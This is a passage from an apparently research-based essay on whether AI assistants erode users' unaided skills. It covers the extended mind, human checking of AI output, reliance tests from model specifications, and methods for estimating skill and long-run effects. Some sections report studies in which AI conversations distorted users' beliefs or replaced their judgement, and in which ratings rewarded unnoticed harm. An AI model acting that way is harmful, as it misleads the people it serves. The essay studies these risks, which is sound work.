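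In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he needs to know in a notebook that he takes everywhere. Inga has an ordinary memory. When both hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and Otto looks it up. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because the notebook does the same job for him as memory does for her. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is rather like testing Inga after damaging her memory. If an assistant can do the same job for its user, then unaided performance is a poor measure of what that user can do.

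Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case a clear one. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can consult it easily, he automatically accepts what he finds there, and he consciously accepted it at some earlier time. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary. In 1998 they expected the internet to lack several of these features except for people who were unusually reliant on computers and trusting of them. Many people now rely on computers and trust them that much, and for a heavy user, an assistant on a phone plausibly has the first two features.

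An AI assistant usually lacks the fourth feature, because most of what it writes is new to the person reading it. That matters less for a task like writing code, which resembles turning a Tetris shape more than having a belief. Clark later compared ChatGPT with human brains and minds in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024). *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a separate category for work with generative AI, somewhere between creation that a person directs from within and the extended thinking of the Otto example.

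Automatic acceptance is more troublesome. Clark and Chalmers also describe a Twin Otto, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and therefore walks to the wrong place. The more completely a tool becomes part of someone's thinking, the less likely they are to catch its errors. They may also have little control over the tool. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment could sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If so, a company can interfere with its users' minds by withdrawing an assistant or replacing it with a different model, whereas someone would have to steal Otto's notebook to do the same to him.

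The extended-mind argument is a persuasive reason to reject the idea that every drop in unaided performance is a harm, but a weaker reason to ignore such drops altogether. People sometimes have to work without the tool or judge whether its output is right, and they may want a skill for reasons other than getting a task done.

### Working without the tool

The most practical reason to keep a skill is that the tool may fail. Trattner cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation* for the observation that automation can make work safer while giving people fewer chances to maintain their skills.

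How much a lost skill matters depends on how often people have to take over and how much harm a failure does. Suppose someone does 1,000 similar tasks a year and has no assistant for 10 of them. If staying in practice raises their chance of doing such a task properly from 30% to 80%, they will do about five more tasks properly each year. If the practice takes 20 hours a year, that is four hours for each additional success, which would be well worth it for emergency surgery but far too much for routine letters.

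An unaided person is seldom the best substitute for a failed AI tool. AI now outperforms most people at much of the work they hand over to it, so a second assistant from another company would usually be a better backup, and many tasks can wait until the first one works again. The need for a fallback is therefore not a general reason to keep skills. It is still a reason when waiting is impossible and a single event, such as a power cut, disables every tool at once, or when the tool works but the person cannot use it because of an exam rule, an employer's policy or the price.

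A reward based on one conversation contains no information about any of these things. A longer record of the same user's conversations wouldn't either, if the failure that mattered had not happened yet. Someone would have to estimate the probability of that failure from evidence outside those conversations.

### Checking the tool's work

People who can do a task themselves are usually better at noticing when someone else has done it badly. Current assistants still make mistakes, so it seems natural to want their users to keep the skill of checking. However, the value of a human check falls as the AI improves, and can become negative. Let $a$ be the share of the AI's answers that are right, $d$ the share of its errors that the user catches and corrects, and $f$ the share of its right answers that the user wrongly changes. After checking, the share of right answers is

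$$a(1-f) + (1-a)d,$$

which is an improvement only if

$$(1-a)\,d > a f.$$

Suppose a user corrects half of an AI's errors but also changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the user's checking raises accuracy to 87.6%. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same checking lowers accuracy to 96.1%. The user is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second the work would be more accurate without the checking.

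This is a strong objection to keeping a human in charge of every answer, but it assumes that all errors are equally serious and that every check is a second opinion. A person who spoils several answers where mistakes do little harm, but prevents one disaster, may have done well. Some checks, such as running a program on a file whose correct total is already known, rarely spoil a right answer. Users also know things that the AI may not, especially what they wanted. An assistant can write perfect code for a request that left out an important requirement, and another AI that checks the code against the same request will not find the omission. The most important checking skill to keep may therefore be the ability to describe a good result, which is a much smaller skill than producing one.

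People may also not notice that they have become worse at checking AI output. Tsim and colleagues cite research in which people detected fewer AI errors as their reliance grew, while their confidence stayed the same. They also describe an experiment in which medical students made less accurate diagnoses with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation, and the students' confidence stopped matching how often they were right.

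Trattner's two measures, the epistemic transfer effect and the tool-removal cost, can together show whether an assistant teaches people to judge claims. Trattner calls the result "verification on loan" when people judge claims better with the tool but later, without it, do about as well as a comparison group who practised in some other way. If their later scores are clearly lower than the comparison group's, Trattner calls the result a transfer penalty, and if they are clearly higher, a capability gain.

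Researchers need to define "about as well" in advance, for example as a difference of no more than five percentage points in either direction. The lack of a statistically significant difference is not enough, since a small study can miss a large effect. Trattner's own trial with health claims was inconclusive by this standard. Just after practice, participants who had seen the AI's verdict first were right on 88.6% of claims with the AI and 69.2% without it. For those who had seen the evidence first, the figures were 92.1% and 64.3%. Some of the drop could come from tiredness, because everyone had the AI for the first four claims of this test and not for the last four.

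The trial also could not measure whether people can catch an AI that is wrong, because its AI was always right. Judging a claim alone and noticing a bad answer are different skills, and Trattner recommends that researchers studying the second vary whether the advice is correct. With good assistants, they would have to plant the errors, because if an AI is right 98% of the time, a participant who sees ten answers has an 82% chance of seeing no error. Ordinary users also get very little practice at catching mistakes, because the mistakes are rare.

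Trattner expects retained skill to matter most when people use a tool repeatedly, the task has strategies they can learn, they are likely to face similar situations without equivalent help, and errors have serious consequences. All four conditions may hold for a journalist who verifies claims every day, but hardly any hold for someone who occasionally checks a fact about a film.

### Skills that lead to other skills

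Some skills are worth having mainly because they make others possible. A child who never learns what a fraction is will struggle with algebra, even with a calculator to handle every fraction. Tsim and colleagues describe a second-year medical trainee whose AI-written patient note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. Writing notes may not matter much for its own sake, but the thinking that goes into them is part of learning to diagnose.

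They also describe mis-skilling, which means acquiring a flawed skill that looks sound. This can be worse than never-skilling when later skills depend on the flawed one, because the learner has no reason to go back and fix it.

Defenders of delegation can answer that which skills are foundational depends on the tools people use. Most programmers today never learn to write machine instructions, as earlier programmers had to, and they build far larger programs. Clark and Chalmers point out that children already learn with language and other tools, so their brains develop to complement those tools. The traditional order of a course may only reflect what people had to do by hand when the course was designed. If AI also outperforms people at the more advanced task, there may be no reason to learn the foundation.

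I find this reply convincing for particular techniques but less so for understanding. Programmers who cannot write machine code can still usually explain what their program should do, whereas the medical trainee lacked an explanation of the work itself. Calculators and navigation systems also do narrow jobs, while a chatbot can take over the planning and reasoning that a student would otherwise use to learn almost anything else. Researchers can test whether one skill is a prerequisite for another by teaching the later skill to people who have the earlier one and people who don't. Until they have tested a given pair, a reward that protects the earlier skill rests on a guess about how people learn.

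### Skills people want to have

Someone may want to speak Spanish with their grandmother, write their own songs or understand the proof of a theorem. A translation app or a chatbot can produce the words, the song or the proof, but the person still wouldn't have what they wanted. This is true even when AI is better at the task. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, and people still study chess because they enjoy being able to play it.

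However, this reason depends on the person rather than the skill. Two people can ask for the same translation, one because they are learning Spanish and the other because they need to complain about a hotel. If an assistant made both of them practise, it would impose the first person's goal on the second. One person's wishes can also conflict. A learner may want to speak Spanish but also want the answer right now, and it isn't obvious that the wish to learn should always take priority. The strongest reply is therefore that people who want a skill can say so, or practise at another time, and that an assistant should otherwise do as they ask.

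That reply works best when people notice what they are giving up. The students who used the open chatbot in Bastani and colleagues' study did not notice, so they had no reason to ask for a different kind of help.

### A society's stock of expertise

A skill can also matter to people who do not have it. Patients benefit when some doctors can diagnose without software, even if their own doctor never has to. Experts train the next generation, notice faults in widely used tools, and make it possible for a society to stop relying on those tools. Each person may delegate sensibly, and the number of experts may still fall below what everyone would want. Lambiotte's model of a population that cannot easily return to unaided work is a version of this problem.

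A society doesn't need everyone to keep every skill. A few specialists may be enough if they can teach others quickly when needed. AI can also store and teach what past experts knew. AI increasingly makes discoveries that human experts could not, so the knowledge available to a society may grow while fewer people can reproduce it unaided.

Even if there is too little human expertise, changing how an assistant answers individual requests looks like a poor remedy. It would burden users for the sake of a public benefit, probably without their knowledge. Professional training, licensing and paid practice make that burden visible and open to debate. They can also focus on a few hundred people who need a skill, whereas a reward would affect everyone who asked for help with a similar task. The danger of a shortage is greatest when entry-level work disappears, because novices need easy tasks to practise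 on before they can become specialists.

### Tests of healthy reliance

A developer cannot work through all these reasons for every conversation, so a more general test of whether reliance is healthy is useful. The test in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is whether the person would endorse their reliance if they reflected on it. The document describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Anthropic also uses it in training, so the test can affect what Claude does.

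Endorsement on reflection works well for the calculator, because most people who thought about losing long division would still not want it back. It also distinguishes the Spanish learner from the hotel guest. Its weakness is that nobody observes the reflection. To judge a loss well, users must know what they have lost, and people are often wrong about their own abilities. Tsim and colleagues report a study of 157 first-year medical students in which 95–98% overestimated their performance on simulated patients. Someone who wrongly believes they could do a task alone may endorse handing it over because of that mistake. A developer who uses this test should therefore ask what users would endorse if they had seen their own unaided results.

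OpenAI uses a different term, "human agency". In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values that include this one (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the aim as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the revised document.

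Agency covers losses that a user might never think about. But "act for themselves" can mean acting without an assistant or acting on one's own decisions with an assistant's help, and the two readings lead to different rewards. Otto acts for himself in the second sense when he consults his notebook. A manager who can now build software with an assistant's help has gained agency only in the second sense.

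The revised Spec also includes a form of the reflection test. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI tells its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, a model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's actual decision. OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". An assistant can therefore mention that a student may want to try the problem first, but this passage does not permit it to withhold help that the student still wants.

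Research on overreliance starts from the quality of the AI's output. By the simplest definition, people rely on an AI too much if they accept answers they should have rejected. Researchers can measure this without guessing at anyone's deeper wishes. But by this definition, nobody could rely too much on a perfectly accurate AI, even a student who copied all its answers and learned nothing.

Tsim and colleagues propose to look instead at whether a learner has put the task in the right category. Their framework, SCAN, has four:

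| Category | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Substitute | The AI does a task that the learner has no knowledge of and cannot check. |
| Complement | A learner with real expertise and the AI do together what neither could do alone. |
| Aid | The AI supports a learner who keeps making the judgements. |
| Non-Negotiable | The learner works with human experts, because the task needs human judgement or because handing it to AI would cost too much learning. |

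On this account, a common mistake is to treat an Aid task as a Substitute one. The same task can also move between categories as a person learns. Tsim and colleagues developed this version for medical training and present it as a source of untested predictions. It doesn't define how much lost learning is too much, so the hardest decision is still a matter of judgement.

### Three users and one transcript

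Suppose three people have identical conversations with an assistant. Each asks for a short program that combines a folder of spreadsheets and reports the totals. The assistant replies with 60 lines of working code and two sentences on how to run it, and the user says thanks and leaves.

One user is a student whose programming course assigned this program as an exercise and ends with an exam that doesn't allow AI. Another is a busy expert who has written dozens of such programs. The third is the treasurer of a small charity, who has never programmed and will have to keep the program working when the bank changes its file layout.

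| User | Endorsement on reflection | Agency | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Doubtful, if they care about the exam or the subject | The homework is done, but they are no better at programming | None in the simple sense, because the code is right. In SCAN, they have probably treated an Aid task as a Substitute one. |
| Expert | Very likely | More time for work they prefer | Unlikely, because they can read the code and judge it |
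| Treasurer | Likely for the program itself, less so for being unable to tell when it goes wrong | They can do something new today, but may be stuck later | A serious risk, because they cannot check the code |

The expert's case is the easiest because writing one more such program would teach them almost nothing, and they keep enough skill to check the result and manage without the assistant. If they delegated everything for years, they might lose that skill, but this conversation would contribute very little to the loss.

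The student needs to keep the skill mainly because later parts of the course depend on it, and also because the assistant is known to be unavailable during the exam. A hint or a question about what the student had tried would be a better reply for them, but a worse one for the expert, who would reasonably give it a low rating.

The treasurer needs to notice when the program has broken, but does not necessarily need to learn programming, because an assistant will probably be able to repair the program when the bank changes its files. If the new layout makes the program skip a column, it may keep producing totals that look reasonable but are wrong. A useful reply would add a test file with a known total and a sentence on what to do if the totals disagree. This would take the treasurer two minutes to learn and the expert a few seconds to read. If applied only to the treasurer's present knowledge,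 SCAN would class the whole task as Substitute, since they can neither do it nor check it. But they should learn at least the checking, because of their later responsibility.

The CollabLLM reward would score all three conversations alike. A reward that took account of the user's situation $s$, as well as the transcript $t$ and the goal $g$, could give them different scores:

$$R(t \mid g, s).$$

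This could still be a conversation-level reward. A developer could tell the scoring model that the user is a student with an exam in June and ask whether the reply suits them, without waiting for the exam. The example is therefore a stronger argument for giving the reward more information about the user than for extending its horizon. A longer horizon would help establish whether the recommended reply improved the student's exam result or helped the treasurer notice a wrong total.

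The assistant may have some of that information during the conversation. Newsroom America reports that the revised Model Spec has a new subsection on how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. Without such context, the assistant can supply the code and ask whether the user will have to maintain it. The expert can ignore the question and the treasurer has good reason to answer it, but the student may prefer not to mention that the code is for homework.

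## Estimating unaided skill from the records of deployed assistants

An assistant would not need to ask whether a program was homework if it already knew what the user could do alone. The companies that run assistants have records of many conversations with the same people, but unaided skill is hard to estimate from these records because they show people working with help, and only on the tasks they chose to bring.

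### Tasks that never reach the assistant

Suppose someone's work involves ten equally common kinds of task, and they can't do six of them. They ask an assistant about those six and do the other four alone. Over the next year they learn four of the six, so they now ask about only two. Their unaided skill has doubled, from four kinds of task to eight. But the records from before and after contain only tasks the person couldn't do at the time, so an analyst who used them to estimate how often the person could have managed alone would get zero both times.

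In symbols, unaided skill is

$$\theta = p\,x + (1-p)\,y,$$

where $p$ is the delegation level, $x$ is the share of delegated tasks that the person could have done alone, and $y$ is the share of the other tasks that they can do alone. In the example, $x$ is 0 and $y$ is 1, so skill rises from 0.4 to 0.8 as $p$ falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Conversations can at best tell the company about $x$. Even $p$ is partly hidden, because the company sees the six kinds of task but not the ten. If it somehow learned $p$, it would still know only that skill was between 0 and 0.4 in the first year and between 0 and 0.8 in the second, which leaves open whether skill rose or fell.

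When people don't ask an assistant for help with a task, they may be able to do it alone, but they may also have taken it to another company's assistant, asked a colleague or given up on it. People also ask for help with things they can do well themselves, like the expert who wanted a spreadsheet program. Measuring a person's unaided skill requires observing work they did without help and did not choose for being easy.

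### Outages and bans

Customer support comes close to meeting this condition, because customers keep writing in when the AI is down. Economists studied support agents whose employer had given them an AI tool that suggested replies during text chats. The tool sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours, and the agents then had to answer alone. When the tool worked, chats were immediately 10–15% shorter than before it was introduced. During outages, agents who had used the tool for a month were not much faster than they had been before its introduction, but agents who had used it for three months were. They seem to have learned from the suggestions, as the improvement appeared among agents who usually followed them but not among those who often ignored them.

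This evidence that people can learn from an AI that gives them answers is encouraging but not strong. Outages were rare and may not have been random. The estimated time savings were also larger during outages than when the tool was working, which suggests that customers may have had easier problems then. The economists could measure only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem.

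The method is hard to apply to a general chatbot. During an outage the chatbot company's records are empty, so someone else has to record what users do, and many users can switch to a rival assistant. *Beyond Code* (2025) avoids the first problem by using records made during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT by GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Productivity fell by 15.2% among programmers new to the site and did not change significantly among more established users.

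That fall is what Trattner calls a tool-removal cost, so it doesn't show whether the new programmers had lost any ability. The call-centre comparison is more informative because it is between unaided work from before the tool arrived and unaided work after months of AI use.

Losing a tool unexpectedly can also make people perform below their ability. In a laboratory experiment with 71 undergraduates, researchers promised ChatGPT to a randomly chosen group and then staged a technical fault. Those students wrote less and took longer than students who had never expected help. An outage may therefore exaggerate a loss of skill. The same bias would make an improvement harder to detect, which slightly strengthens the call-centre result.

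### Planned spells without help

A planned break from language models avoids the surprise of an outage. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a diary study in which ten frequent users in South Korea gave up language models for four working days. The participants put tasks off, dropped some and accepted lower standards. One stopped polishing English emails to a professor. Another said they would not have joined if they had had a coding assignment that week, because they had never coded without ChatGPT.

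That remark shows how the selection problem returns, because people who choose when to go without help will choose an easy week and avoid the tasks they can't do. All ten participants thought using language models had got in the way of their skills, but the researchers did not test those skills and had recruited people who depended on the technology.

A company could estimate unaided skill better by inviting a random sample of users to take the tests that Huang and Vishnoi propose, in which people do randomly chosen tasks without AI. This assumes that the people who accept resemble those who decline, make an effort, and don't use another assistant.

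Such tests would be more useful for comparing assistants than for judging individuals. If someone can do half of all tasks, their score on ten of them will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. The average score of 1,000 people would be off by less than two points. A company could therefore learn which of two versions of an assistant leaves its users more capable, but it could not tell from ten answers whether a single conversation had taught one person anything.

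### Changes in what people ask

Tracking how a person's requests change would be an easier way to estimate their unaided skill. A user who asks for whole programs in January and about single error messages in June may well have learned to program. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examines the related question of which patterns of use accompany growing reliance.

This method assumes that only the user's skill changed the requests, but a new job, a better model or a teacher can also change them. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), an analysis of 500 educational conversations, reports that the way a course deployed its AI tool was a better predictor of how students used it than the tool's design or the students' preferences. Students may stop asking for complete answers because they have learned the subject or because a lecturer told them to stop.

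In its *Learning curves* report, Anthropic (2026) compared newer and longer-standing users over one week of Claude use in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 points when it also controlled for model, country and type of use. The longer-standing users brought work that required more education, and they were less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction.

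Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice, based on a comparison of different people in the same week. It did not follow anyone over time, so early adopters may have been different from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that people who get poor results are more likely to leave. If half of all new users succeed 60% of the time and half 70%, the average is 65%. If everyone in the less successful half quits, the average rises to 70% even though nobody has improved.

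Even if practice explains the whole gap, the gap is in how well people perform with Claude's help. Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded. A person can also get better at directing Claude while their ability to work alone improves, declines or stays the same.

### Clues in the user's own words

People reveal some of what they know when they write to an assistant. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether those clues predict what people can do afterwards without help. In their main test, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with help from an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then played two similar endings alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time, which it would pass on to anyone who asked. A panel of language models labelled each message the players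 wrote.

| Share of a player's messages | Correlation with assisted score | Correlation with unaided score |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud, such as explaining a planned move | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| Asking for the move | 0.38 | −0.22 |

Players who asked for moves tended to score better in the assisted game and worse when playing alone afterwards. Among the 97 players who finished every game, those who did well with help tended to do somewhat worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). One player typed "where?!" and then "now?" four times, won in 68 seconds, and did badly alone. Another never asked for a move, lost heavily and complained that the assistant was unhelpful, then tied for the best unaided score in the study. A reward based on either success or satisfaction would have been higher for the first player's conversation.

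The negative correlation might not hold elsewhere. Because the assistant always had the best move, the assisted score partly measured how willing people were to ask for its help. Siyan and colleagues also screened out skilled players. In ordinary use, experts will often do well both with and without help, which would push the correlation upwards. Access to the assistant did no detectable harm on average. Players who had used it finished their unaided games with 0.25 more discs, out of 64, than players who never had it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

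Thinking aloud may be a sign that someone was already paying attention, rather than a cause of learning. It could still predict skill just as well, but training an assistant with rewards for getting people to think aloud might change what they type without changing what they learn.

Before a company used these clues to estimate skill, it would need to freeze its prediction formula and test it on new people doing ordinary work, such as writing or programming. Siyan and colleagues admitted only people who could write a good prompt and tested them immediately after the assisted game, so the new tests should include less proficient users and take place weeks later. Their assistant also had the right answer every time, which real assistants don't. The company would also need to check the labels in each new setting. In a blind check, the model panel's labels closely matched a person's for requests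 for moves (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but matched less closely for thinking aloud (0.62).

The company should also check that its formula beats a simple guess. Dong, Buchakjian-Tweedy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance*, using StudyChat, a public collection of 16,851 exchanges between students and a chatbot in a university AI course. They summarised each student's semester with 14 features, such as the number of messages and the share that asked the chatbot to write something, and used them to predict grades for students the model had not seen. For total exam marks, guessing the middle score for everyone was off by 6.95 points on average, while the best reported model was off by 6.91. On the third exam, all three reported models did worse than the guess.

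*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that students took these exams without a language model, so the exams are a fair test of unaided skill. The result is strong evidence against estimating that skill from crude summaries of chatbot use, but weaker evidence against estimating it from a close reading of what students wrote, which Dong and colleagues did not attempt. With only 175 students, they could also have missed a weak signal. A correlation of 0.36 is itself fairly weak, accounting for only about 13% of the variation between people.

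Even a close reading of a conversation doesn't show what the student did before and after it. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) used a platform that recorded students' work on assignments as well as their chats, so annotators could label whether a student had tried each problem before asking about it and how the student changed the answer afterwards. The students later took a 20-minute exam with the chatbot switched off. The logic-puzzle experiment's estimate of latent skill also drew on unaided work from before and after the help. A chatbot company usually has only the chats.

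### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of possible harm in such records, looked for "disempowerment potential" rather than skill loss. This is the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or take over actions that ought to express the user's own values. The study covered 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the risk in the rest from none to severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of conversations.

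Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1% of those on software development. There were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message the AI had written and regretting it. These figures are rough, because the model's ratings were checked against a lenient standard: over 95% fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

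Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and in those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was lower than average where users had acted against their values, probably because many already regretted it. User ratings can therefore reflect harm that people notice before the conversation ends, but they may reward harm that people don't notice.

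These rates provide little evidence about deskilling. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. They rate help with technical tasks as harmless. A programmer who could no longer program without Claude would probably not be counted.

Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to one conversation at a time. A conversation in which someone asks a hundred times what to say to a partner might get a severe rating, but each request could look minor in a separate conversation. Harm can also compound in ways that no single conversation reveals. For example, a user might end a friendship because an AI wrongly called the friend manipulative, then ask months later for advice about being lonely. The second conversation may be accurate and kind, and an analyst who saw only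 that one would have no reason to connect it with the first.

A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected. Seventy-six severe cases in 100,000 conversations could be one case each for 76 people or all 76 for one person, which would be much more worrying for that person. Researchers can distinguish these patterns only with records that link each person's conversations.

### Access, linked records and consent

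No single organisation holds all the evidence. An AI company has a user's conversations with its own assistant, a rival company may have the user's other conversations, and a school or employer may have results from the user's unaided work. Outside researchers mostly depend on small public collections like StudyChat or on what companies choose to publish. Sharma and colleagues released their prompts and rating scales so that other companies could repeat the analysis, but outside researchers lack the conversations needed to do so.

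OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a system that uses models to label moments of learning in conversations with names removed, following the same learner over time. It combines these labels with standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, which students take through ChatGPT, and with exam scores where a school supplies them. OpenAI is studying the system with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18, in partnership with the University of Tartu and Stanford University. The partners were still working on new ways to measure learning when Stanford SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* was published.

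Exam scores could solve much of the selection problem, because students can't choose to be examined only on what they know. Researchers would still have to match nearly every student to their scores. In StudyChat, 28 of the 203 student records had no matching grades, and if those students had struggled, leaving them out would make the results look better than they were. Tests that students take through ChatGPT have another weakness, since nothing obvious stops a student from opening a second assistant.

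Following a person for a year also requires keeping data about them for that long. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to study longer trends using conversations that users had rated. In that sample, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether conversations in general had changed or the mix of users leaving ratings had. A company could save a short summary of each user's skills and delete the text, but it would have to know in advance what to include.

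A summary of someone's unaided skill would be sensitive, because an employer might want to know which job applicants can't work without AI. People who let a company use their conversations to improve its models have not obviously agreed to let the company grade them. Removing names gives limited protection, because a year of someone's conversations may well mention their job, town and family.

Asking users for consent brings back a form of the selection problem. Students who copy their homework from a chatbot have good reason to refuse, and they may be the ones whose skills most need measuring. A company could check for this by comparing people who accept with people who decline on something it already knows about both groups, such as how often they ask for complete answers. This would mean analysing the records of people who had just refused, so the company should ask all its users about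 the comparison first.

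## Predicting long-run outcomes from short-run measures

Even with its users' consent and good tests of their unaided skill, a company has to wait a year to measure how a new version of its assistant affects people over a year. It would help to predict those effects from first-week measures such as ratings, messages and short quizzes. Economists and online platforms have worked on this kind of prediction for years, mostly to forecast earnings, purchases and return visits.

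### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out what is now the standard method. A surrogate is a short-run measure that stands in for a long-run outcome, as tumour size sometimes stands in for survival in cancer trials. A surrogate index combines several of them into one prediction of the outcome. The method uses two samples, neither of which is complete:

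| Sample | Version of the assistant | Short-run measures | Later unaided skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Known | Known | Missing |
| Observational | Missing | Known | Known |

For an assistant, the experimental sample might be users who got either the old or the new version at random last week. The observational sample might be past students whose ratings the company kept and whose later exam marks their school supplied. From the past students, the company learns what later skill to expect from someone with given short-run measures. It then makes that prediction for everyone in the experiment and compares the average for the two versions. When the company assigns versions purely at random, the estimated long-run effect is

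$$\hat{\tau} = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=0], \qquad \mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\, X=x].$$

Here $W$ is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one, $S$ is the set of short-run measures, $X$ is what the company knew about the user beforehand, and $Y$ is later unaided skill. The company estimates the index $\mu$ in the observational sample and computes the two averages in the experimental sample. If the estimate were reliable, a conversation-level reward could include it as a stand-in for continuation value, and training would not need data from after the conversation.

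The method depends on three assumptions. The first is unconfounded treatment, which means that among users with the same $X$, which version someone gets is unrelated to how well they would have done anyway. Random assignment guarantees this, but letting users turn on a "study mode" themselves would not, because the most motivated students would probably choose it.

The second assumption, surrogacy, is that the short-run measures capture the new version's whole effect on later skill. If two users have the same background, ratings and quiz scores but used different versions, knowing which version each used must not help predict their later skill. This fails if the new version reduces practice in a way that the measures miss. It is also doubtful for any permanent change, because the assistant keeps affecting its users after the first week.

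The third condition, comparability, requires the relation between short-run measures and later skill to be the same in both samples. Suppose the past students used an older assistant that often made mistakes. The most satisfied students may have been those who knew enough to correct it, in which case high ratings would have gone with high exam marks. With a newer assistant that is nearly always right, students might be satisfied however little they know, and the relation could disappear.

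Athey and colleagues show that the company can't test these assumptions with only the two samples. The company doesn't know both the version and the long-run outcome for anyone in either sample, so no pattern in the data could prove the assumptions wrong.

Researchers can test the method where they already know the long-run result. Athey and colleagues used a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They hid the long-run outcomes at one site, Riverside, and hid who had received training at the other three. With six quarters of data, they came close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years, and their standard errors were 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to predict a company's revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue. Both results are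 encouraging, but early employment and early revenue are early measures of the outcome itself, whereas a user's rating of a conversation is not an early measure of their skill.

### A change that raises satisfaction and lowers skill

Suppose that across past users, each extra point of satisfaction goes with 0.5 more points on an unaided test six months later. The company then changes the assistant so that it gives answers faster, without first asking what the user has tried. In a randomised experiment, satisfaction rises by two points. The index predicts a gain in skill of

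$$0.5 \times 2 = +1.$$

Six months later, the company tests everyone and finds that users of the faster version score three points lower than the others. This is a surrogate paradox. The change improved the short-run measure but worsened the outcome the measure was supposed to predict.

At least two explanations fit these numbers. Satisfaction may help people learn, perhaps because they study for longer when they enjoy it. In that case, the faster answers add one point by raising satisfaction and subtract four by reducing practice, which the ratings don't measure. Alternatively, satisfaction may have no effect on learning. Motivated people may both like the assistant more and learn more, so satisfaction and learning would be correlated across users, while faster answers please people without motivating them. Then the faster answers subtract three points by reducing practice and add none through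 satisfaction. The company's original data would look the same under both explanations.

Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were also likely to buy, so clicks predict purchases. An index built on clicks would then predict too many purchases from a clickbait advertisement, which gets many clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Athey and colleagues suggest adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website. Similarly, an index built on practice scores would have wrongly predicted higher exam scores from Bastani and colleagues' open chatbot, which raised practice scores while exam scores fell.

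The company could also count how many problems users attempt before asking for help. Suppose each additional attempt is associated with 0.8 more points of later skill, attempts are unrelated to satisfaction across users, and the faster version reduces attempts by five. The index now correctly predicts a change of $0.5 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 5 = -3$ points. But the company had to suspect that attempts mattered and record them before the experiment began.

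Two papers from 2026 deal with narrower faults in the surrogate index. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) addresses hidden causes, such as motivation, that can make a short-run measure and a later outcome rise together. It uses two kinds of variable as indirect evidence of the hidden cause. One kind, such as a test score from before a training course, is related to motivation but unaffected by the treatment or the short-run measures. The other, such as a survey of confidence after the course, may be affected by the treatment but has no effect of its own on the final outcome. With data from Job Corps, a US training programme, the method's estimates came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased.

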